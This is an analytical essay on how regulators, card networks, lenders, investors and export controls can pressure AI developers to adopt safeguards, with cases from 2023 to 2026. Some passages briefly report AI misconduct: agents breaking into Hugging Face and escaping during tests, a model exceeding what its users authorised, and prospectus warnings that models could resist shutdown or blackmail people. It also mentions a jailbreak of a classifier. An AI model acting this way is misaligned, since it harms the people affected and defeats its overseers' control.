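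Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It may not block other techniques as reliably, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding new ways round the safeguards. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. No outside tester appears to have published a check on whether the fix has held since.

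The fix also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got just past the edge of the blocked area would reach nothing dangerous. It had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users had complained. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the order made Fable 5 less useful to programmers and hardly any safer.

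Anthropic's other promises may matter more than the classifier. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas affecting national security, and provide staff and computing power to help test them. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A shared scale would help officials decide when to act. However, the first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute, since a jailbreak would score low if other models already gave the same help without one.

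### Complaints about the process

Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation criticised the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but objected that this decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after launch, when customers were already relying on the model. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

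Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, thought export controls were the wrong tool. They kept the model from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using it to strengthen their defences. The order also undercut the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

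The government's demands were also unclear. Some officials said Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak. Another said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which Anthropic could not control. A third possibility was that Anthropic had to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which experts doubt any developer can do. Nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, so an order triggered by one could be issued against any developer, however careful. This raises e, the chance of punishment despite taking precautions, in the compliance condition.

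The quarrel with the Pentagon made things worse. Officials said the two disputes were unrelated, but Hegseth publicly cited the order as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic. A developer that saw the order as revenge would learn to avoid offending the government, but nothing about safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also make AI companies less open with officials about what their models can do. That would be serious, because the government relies on developers to tell it about models it cannot yet see.

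### How fast and how lasting

| Block | Length | Main changes before it ended | Evidence on whether they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 28 days | Privacy notice, objection form, stated age | The changes did not stop false statements; the Garante later found breaches, but a court annulled its fine |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | 12 days | Limits on editing photographs of real people | Reuters still got sexualised images from 67% of requests in late January, from the US and Britain |
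| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | 22 days | The same, plus a written commitment | The same |
| Fable 5 worldwide, 2026 | 18 days | New classifier, promises of earlier testing | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked, by Anthropic's count |

Developers responded in some way to all four blocks within a month, whereas only about half of the sanctions between states in Morgan and colleagues' data ended within a year. A developer loses money every day its hosted service is off, and it can change the service quickly. The authorities also asked for or accepted little. Italy got a form and an age question, and Malaysia and Indonesia accepted assurances from the company they had just found inadequate.

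The American government had its own researchers test the new classifier. That probably explains much of the difference between the results for Fable 5 and Grok, although blocking one known technique is also easier than stopping an image tool from producing images of people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia could have kept their leverage until the safeguard worked by repeating the Reuters test before restoring access, which required only some photographs and an afternoon's work. Once service resumes, a regulator has to find a new breach and impose a second block, which is harder to justify for a partial failure than for the original scandal.

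### Later releases

All of these blocks were compellence, because the models were already public. The blocks would do more good if they also led developers to test later models more carefully or delay releasing them. There is some evidence that this happened after the Italian case. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, because Ireland's data protection regulator had not received enough information about its effect on privacy. Google launched it there a month later with additional privacy controls. Google had just seen a regulator take a competitor's chatbot offline, but the Irish regulator's objections might have been enough to cause the delay without that example.

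The clearest candidate for another case after the Fable 5 order is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House had requested the restriction, the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to limit a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that testing continued during the preview and that OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

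OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor that, according to the government, had refused a similar request. However, OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable 5 order, and a source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Even if the government had never blocked Fable 5, officials might have made the same request and OpenAI might have agreed. The order probably made OpenAI less likely to refuse, but it probably didn't prompt the review.

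OpenAI was already objecting to the arrangement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report critics' concern that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. The delay also shows that such a review may get only 13 days, in which testers can look for ways round a filter but can't do much about a fault that comes from how the developer trained the model.

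There is no comparable sign that xAI delayed a release or tested one more thoroughly. It added restrictions later in 2026, but only after further talks with Ofcom, so they are better evidence of continuing pressure than of a lesson learned in January.

OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without any order or known request from a government. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised it to do.

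The decision may still have had financial motives. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and California sued over the intrusion seven weeks after the Astra report. A company in that position might well expect lawsuits or a block if another model misbehaved. If those fears decided the matter, outsiders would be seeing successful deterrence. But the decision also shows that a developer can postpone a major release without being blocked, so a delay that follows a block is weak evidence that the block caused it.

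OpenAI's customers would also mind the fault in Astra, because a business doesn't want an agent on its systems that exceeds instructions. The people who used Grok to undress strangers got what they asked for, and most of the victims weren't paying customers. A developer has a commercial reason to test for harm to its customers, because that harm loses it sales, but it has much less reason to test for harm to everyone else unless someone outside the company makes that harm expensive.

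## Could lenders, investors and card networks make AI developers adopt safeguards?

Private companies can also make it expensive for a developer to harm outsiders, without a new law. Card networks have forced websites to change within days. Lenders and investors have rarely put this kind of pressure on AI developers, although the largest developers depend far more on their money than on card payments.

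### Pornhub and the card networks

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that Pornhub, a free video site, carried recordings of rape and child abuse. Anyone could upload a video, and visitors could download copies. Visa and Mastercard soon said they were reviewing their ties to the site. On 8 December Pornhub limited uploads to people whose identity it had checked and stopped most downloads. Two days later Mastercard ended card payments there anyway, saying its own inquiry had found illegal material, and Visa suspended its own. On 14 December Pornhub removed every video from uploaders it had not verified, roughly 9 million out of 13 million.

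Pornhub earned much of its money from advertising, so losing card payments did not cut off most of its income. But its owner, MindGeek, also ran many paid sites that relied on cards. Visa soon let some of those sites take cards again because they showed only professional productions. Neither network restored payments to Pornhub. In 2022 both networks also stopped payments for advertising on Pornhub, days after a federal judge allowed a woman to sue Visa over videos of her as a child. The networks evidently cared about their own legal risk as well as the victims.

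The removal was crude because it included lawful videos as well as illegal ones, and it covered only one company. In April 2021 Kristof wrote about similar recordings on XVideos, a rival with even more visitors. Since October 2021 Mastercard has required banks that process payments for any adult site to make sure the site verifies the age and identity of everyone shown and reviews material before publishing it. A site gains less by taking in banned videos if every competitor that accepts cards faces the same rule, but a site that relies on advertising can ignore it.

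### Civitai and the models that moved

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. Many are small add-on files that let a larger model reproduce one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, and 96% of those people were women.

In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules to satisfy its card processor, but the processor dropped the site in May because it still allowed AI-generated sexual images. Within days Civitai banned models of real people, citing the demands of payment companies and new laws. President Trump had just signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, so pressure from payment companies was probably not the only reason for the ban.

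By July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. That is about a seventh of the number in *Deepfakes on Demand*, though the two counts may not cover the same models. The ban made the models harder to find but, like any pressure on open-weight models after release, it did not remove copies already on people's computers.

### Rules without a public process

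Critics object that payment companies can in effect ban lawful speech without a vote, a hearing or an appeal. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed some titles. Itch.io, which sells the work of independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, so people who made lawful games lost sales too.

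Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded limits on lawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, said processors had pointed to a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage Mastercard's brand. A developer who wanted to challenge the decision could not easily find out who had made it.

Payment companies can also act against small sites and spare large ones. In January 2026 X limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, so the card networks were handling payments for a tool that digitally undressed strangers. Neither Visa nor Mastercard is known to have stopped handling X's payments. If they treat a small site more harshly than a large one for similar images, developers will learn that growing larger protects them.

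Card networks would find it much harder to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous than to recognise a sexual image, and they have no laboratory to test models. They also have less influence over developers that sell mainly to businesses, because large customers can pay by bank transfer. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

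### How a loan becomes computing power

AI developers need more hardware than they want to buy, so they rent much of it from companies that borrow to pay for it. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, as Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports. A new company that exists only for this deal uses the money to buy the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Anthropic's rent over five years repays the lenders.

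About $43.5 billion of the package is senior debt, which has first claim on the rent and the equipment. The remaining $19.5 billion is subordinated, so its holders get paid only after the senior lenders. Blackstone planned to supply about $9 billion of this riskier debt at a yield above 10%, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, while companies with similar credit typically pay about 7% in public bond markets.

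Broadcom also guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the shortfall up to that level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If the chip company still owed $60 billion and the chips sold for only $20 billion, Broadcom would add $23.5 billion to bring the total to $43.5 billion. Senior lenders, who hold 69% of the debt, would recover their full $41.4 billion. Subordinated lenders would recover only $2.1 billion of their $18.6 billion, which is why their debt pays so much more.

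Under a separate agreement, Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips, or find a partner to do so, through notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of this type of chip, so the notes could cover about a third of it. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest.

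Other developers use similar chains. In a 2025 deal that Mint described, more than 30 banks lent $38 billion to a landlord building data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle leases the buildings and OpenAI uses them. The banks have no contract with OpenAI, so they could impose a safety condition only through the landlord's agreement with Oracle and Oracle's agreement with OpenAI.

### What lenders ask for now

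Lenders do attach conditions to AI deals, but the conditions protect their money. SpaceX, which owns xAI, arranged more than $40 billion in 2026 to lease Nvidia chips. It also wants to put data centres in space, and its lenders feared they could not recover chips from orbit if it defaulted. They tried to forbid SpaceX from launching the chips, according to Asianet Newsable, but it is unclear whether the final agreement includes the ban. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes the contract as a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning SpaceX must pay whatever happens.

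Anthropic has a $15 billion bank credit line with terms that depend on its credit rating (The Business Times, *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, 2026).

| Agreement | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bank credit line | A credit rating of A rather than BBB- | Interest falls from 1.25 to 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark |
| The same | Investment-grade ratings from two of the three main agencies | The banks give up their guarantees and claims on assets |
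| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic | Revenue below an agreed level | Interest rises from 9% to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price |
| Anthropic's chip leases | Certain missed payments or performance failures | Much of the remaining rent may fall due at once |
| SpaceX's chip finance | Chips stay on Earth, if SpaceX agreed | The lenders can reach the chips after a default |

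The revenue condition discourages caution. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion of the notes, the higher rate would cost it another $1.7 billion a year. A six-week delay to a model would trigger the higher rate only if it pushed revenue below the agreed level. D, the cost of complying in the compliance condition, would then be several times the $541 million in the earlier example.

### Drafting a safety covenant

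Lawyers have begun to suggest loan terms that come closer to addressing safety. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) proposes covenants that require a borrower to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk management. It also suggests that borrowers report serious model failures and declare that they know of no misuse of their models. According to the article, such terms probably won't become standard soon.

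These proposals are better suited to companies that use AI in their products than to those that build frontier models. Anthropic could not sign the declaration truthfully, because its prospectus describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers misused Claude in 2025. A requirement for "reasonable" governance is also too vague to stop a release, because a developer can write a policy and appoint a committee without changing the model or delaying its launch.

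A covenant that affected releases would have to specify what triggers it, who tests the model and what happens after a breach. In plain words, it might read:

> The developer will not offer a more capable model to the public, or give it internet access during internal tests, until an outside laboratory passes it. The lenders choose the laboratory, and the developer pays for the tests and gives the laboratory full access. The laboratory tries to make the model help with serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checks whether the model exceeds its instructions. The laboratory reports within 30 days. If the developer goes ahead without a pass, the interest rate rises by four percentage points until the model passes, and for at least 100 days. The lenders may not waive the increase without the laboratory's written consent.

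The trigger includes internal tests because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. It would also need a measurable definition of "more capable", such as a minimum gain on agreed tests, because developers update their models constantly and could call a new model an update. The pass mark would have to be just as definite. For example, the laboratory might pass a model if its specialists spent 200 hours trying to get round the safeguards and failed.

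The compliance condition determines how large the remedy must be. A laboratory with full access would make detection much more likely, so suppose that p is 0.9 and e, the chance of a wrongful penalty, is 0.05. A developer facing a six-week delay worth $541 million would then comply if it stood to lose more than about $636 million. An extra four percentage points of interest on $63 billion would be just enough, since it comes to about $690 million over 100 days.

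Demanding immediate repayment would be a much larger threat but a less believable one, because it could bankrupt the developer and leave the lenders with second-hand chips. Courts may refuse to enforce a large fixed fine if it is out of proportion to the lender's interest in the promise. A moderate rise in interest is more familiar, since Broadcom's notes already include one of the same size. In the Anthropic deal, the chip company is the borrower, so the promise would have to go into the lease, with a rise in rent as the penalty for breaking it.

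Lenders have linked interest rates to borrowers' conduct before. In 2017 ING and other banks gave Philips, the Dutch health technology company, a €1 billion credit line whose rate depended on its sustainability score. A similar link to safety in Anthropic's credit line would probably be too weak to persuade the company to delay a release by six weeks. Even if Anthropic borrowed all $15 billion, the half-percentage-point difference between its best and worst listed rates would amount to only $75 million a year, though that could pay for a lot of testing.

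A single lender that insisted on the covenant might lose the deal. Banks could avoid this by adopting common terms, as they did for dams and pipelines with the Equator Principles. Lenders would also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when the developer breaks the promise. Sending the extra interest to a fund for safety testing would remove this conflict, but it would also give lenders less reason to enforce the covenant.

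### SoftBank's deadline

In the clearest case of an investor changing how a frontier developer is organised, the aim was better returns rather than safeguards. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business arm that limited how much investors could earn. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no such limit. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its business by the end of the year.

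OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. It too wanted a structure that would let it raise more money, so the condition pushed a willing company to meet a deadline, much as some loan conditions have helped governments that already favoured a reform. This case is weak evidence that an investor could impose safeguards on a developer that did not want them.

The deadline also gave leverage to two officials who did want safeguards. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to block the plan, and a long case could have cost OpenAI $20 billion of the investment. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

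California's terms are in the attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before it restructured. Attorney General Rob Bonta then told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the restructuring in court. Delaware's terms require OpenAI's for-profit business to put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Only the nonprofit may appoint and remove the business's directors.

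The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop the release of a product. Its chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the business's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the business's board.

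OpenAI had already announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch. The terms made that power harder to take away, because OpenAI now has to warn Delaware before making significant changes to its governance. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was illusory, since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The committee also has a broader power to halt new AI systems that it finds dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but it did not prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping during tests in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September, but it is not known whether the committee had any part in the decision. California did not rely on the 2025 terms when it sued OpenAI in November. Even so, the two attorneys general got more from OpenAI in writing on safety than any investor or lender is known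 to have got.

### Why financiers rarely ask for more

Investors compete for shares in leading AI developers, so a developer can easily replace one who demands unusual safeguards. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that founders of the most sought-after AI companies now win extra votes, control of the board and vetoes over future financing, while investors accept fewer protections. This happens only in a small part of the market, but that part includes the frontier developers.

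Founders can keep control after a company goes public. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he regards as serving good governance rather than AI safety. Large investors may still have influence in private, as Amazon showed when it took its findings about Fable 5 to Anthropic and then to officials.

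Financial commitments also give developers a reason to keep releasing models. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic's prospectus says new models drive its revenue and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore lead to defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year. That is more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026.

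Tech Times argues that each new chip order makes collective restraint harder, because it adds lenders, chip makers and landlords who profit from continued growth. That seems right about an industry-wide slowdown lasting years, but less convincing about a delay of a few weeks, because Anthropic could easily afford to lose $541 million. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against commitments of $69.8 billion over the next 12 months, and its listing raised about another $79 billion. In a statement on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors had already bought the shares by then, and the promise gives them no way to enforce it.

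The most serious obstacle is that much of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage to outsiders. If it does, the developer has a one in five chance of going bankrupt, in which case a lender owed $10 billion recovers half. The expected harm to outsiders is $500 million, while the lender's expected loss is $10 million. A lender that thought only about its loan would want a $5 million safeguard but not a $50 million one, even if the second would prevent ten times as much harm as it cost.

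Laws that make developers pay for harm would narrow this gap, because each lawsuit would threaten the money that repays the loan. Lenders also have more reason to be cautious than shareholders, since they earn only their interest even if a release succeeds. In the Broadcom deal, however, the guarantee shifts most of the senior lenders' risk to Broadcom, which wants to sell more chips. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, when Anthropic should be its largest customer for them.

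### The credit pullback of November 2026

Lenders became more reluctant to finance data centres in autumn 2026. For *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in financing data centres, and all of them said raising money had become much harder within months. At least 18 data-centre financings had double-digit yields. In early November the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell $500 million of data-centre loans, including $25 million tied to OpenAI's Stargate project.

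The lenders' reasons were financial. Some had already reached their limits on lending to the industry. Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares, said he would avoid chip loans because he did not know how to judge how fast the chips would lose value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). KKR avoided remote sites that would be hard to rent out again. A hedge fund turned down one deal because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late.

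None of these reasons concerned what AI models might do to people. The last one even suggests that lenders would resist a safety covenant. They worried that a customer's right to walk away from a late building could interrupt their income, and a tester's right to delay a model's release could do the same. They would probably accept such a right only if the developer had to keep paying rent during the delay, as SpaceX's lease requires.

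The pullback also hurt smaller companies more than the leading developers. Sales of American bonds backed by data centres were 19.9% lower over three months than in the same period a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. But SpaceX sold more than $30 billion of debt in the week of 16 November, $25 billion of it at about 8.3%. That week Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million.

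Worries about safety may have had more effect on OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its listing amid growing safety risks. Tom's Hardware instead mentions widespread concern about an AI bubble. If safety was the main reason, OpenAI gave up or postponed a chance to raise money because of its models' behaviour, but no investor is known to have demanded that it do so.

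### Listing documents

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers about its main risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models could resist being shut down or blackmail people, and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate. In an earlier draft of the filing, risks took up 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic also admitted that it could misjudge whether a model is safe enough to release.

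These warnings protect the company as well as its investors, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus but have a weaker case if it described the danger. Disclosure law encourages a developer to be honest about its tests but doesn't require it to pass them. The law could still help, because if a developer tells investors it tests every model before release and then skips the tests, shareholders may sue once the truth comes out and the share price falls.

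Anthropic's prospectus did not say how much the company spends on safety, which investors would need to know to judge its effort. The company had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research in one sample week in July. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models matter to investors because they could stop developers from growing. This concern gives shareholders more reason to care about failures that lose customers or provoke a government than about a danger that nobody has noticed.

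### Insurers and shareholder votes

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability has to care about harm to outsiders, because it pays their claims. It could charge less for a well-tested model or refuse to cover an untested one. But many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026.

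When an insurer excludes AI risks from a policy, the developer bears the whole loss, which should make it more careful if it can pay. The exclusion also removes an outsider's reason to inspect the developer's work. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by late 2025, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. An insurer with $300 million at stake might ask for better tests, but it would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to distinguish between them. The insurers now entering AI finance mostly cover the risk that borrowers won't repay their loans. Banks pay them to take on 20% to 50% of that risk.

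Shareholder proposals asking technology companies for more information about AI have usually failed. In 2024 a proposal at Apple for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines received about 37% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix received about 43%. Both were advisory, and neither would have required the company to test a model before release. At Anthropic, a resolution supported by every public shareholder would still fail if the founders voted against it.

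Anthropic's shareholders may have more influence through a lawsuit than through a vote. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, anyone who owns at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty. That is about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Judges generally accept how directors balance these interests if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, so a lawsuit would be more likely to succeed if the board never looked at a model's test results than if it read them and released the model anyway.

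## Can sanctions reach AI developers and governments in other countries?

A developer in another country may have no American lenders, shareholders or public contracts to lose. It may still need American technology, and the United States has used that need to pressure China's AI industry. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs U.S. export controls and keeps the Entity List. Since 2022, sellers have needed the bureau's permission to ship the most powerful AI chips to China.

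### Blacklisted companies and their successors

In 2019 the United States put Sugon, a Chinese server maker with military ties, on the Entity List. Sugon's leaders then formed a new company, Nettrix, using Sugon's technology and customer base, according to TechRepublic. The United States did not list Nettrix until March 2025. After the United States listed Inspur, another server maker, in 2023, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its existing subsidiaries. One of these moved its registered address about two kilometres away from the parent company's. The United States listed six of the subsidiaries in March 2025.

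In September 2025 the bureau tried to close this gap with a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year in November, after trade negotiations with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The rule had been in force for about six weeks. Even a permanent version would miss a successor like Nettrix if the listed company's former managers, rather than the company itself, owned it.

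Intermediaries are another problem. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials had been investigating since 2024 over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department saw a significant risk of diversion and that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The department also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba says the subsidiary has never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

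Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that the listing left out a designation that extends controls to chips made abroad, which include most Nvidia processors. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Either way, a two-year investigation gives a smuggler time to sell chips and set up another company.

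### Replacing American money

Cutting off American investors has had less effect than cutting off chips. In December 2021, the US Treasury banned Americans from investing in SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, just as the company was about to set the price of its shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury accused SenseTime of developing software that could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. SenseTime denied this, postponed the share sale and restarted it ten days later without American buyers.

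Chinese investors, several of them state-backed, had promised to buy most of the shares. SenseTime raised about $740 million, close to the originally planned maximum of $767 million, and began trading on 30 December, about two weeks late. The ban may also have lowered the price, since the shares sold at the bottom of the planned range, but it gave SenseTime little reason to change its products.

The United States added Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer also known as Z.AI, to its Entity List in January 2025. By the end of March, investors backed by three Chinese cities had agreed to invest about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in the company. A year after it was added to the list, Zhipu raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. Its case is a weaker test than SenseTime's, because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy from America but does not stop investors from buying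 its shares. Still, it shows that the stigma of being on the list did not deter investors.

These sums are small compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026. Chinese investors could replace the American money that SenseTime and Zhipu lost, but they might not be able to do the same for a company with Anthropic's costs.

### The listing that officials held back

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose cheap, capable model surprised the industry in January 2025. That year, a senior State Department official accused it of helping China's military and intelligence services and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Also in 2025, a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100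 firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not publish the listings.

Officials wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, which controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals that American defence, car and chip companies need. By June 2026 the department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. It does not appear to have added DeepSeek by early December.

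The delay weakened the threat in two ways. Chinese companies could see that the Entity List depended on the state of trade talks, much as Pakistan could see that American nuclear sanctions depended on the war in Afghanistan. That lowers p, the chance of punishment in the compliance condition. The committee's decision was also secret until June, so DeepSeek could not have changed its behaviour in response.

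### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, so they quickly turned to renting time on them in other countries, which was apparently legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

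The bureau moved to stop it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It applies to the total across data centres that work together as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

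An operator that already served such customers has 90 days to get a licence. The bureau later gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA (2026). A second requirement covers any shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the sale.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to tell companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which Congress has not passed. Yet the bureau now maintains that some past rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements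 contestable. If the government punishes companies for following its advice, they will have less reason to trust its future guidance.

### What delayed the Chinese models

Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Moonshot, another Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 in July and usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. These accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

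The November rule can hardly have caused Z.AI to miss its November date, because the rule had only just taken effect and existing arrangements had 90 days to run. One source blamed the delay partly on measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have been blocking the practice. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

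| | Measures against distillation | Limits on overseas computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies them | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government |
| Stage they affect | Later training that refines a model for particular tasks | The first and largest stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities |
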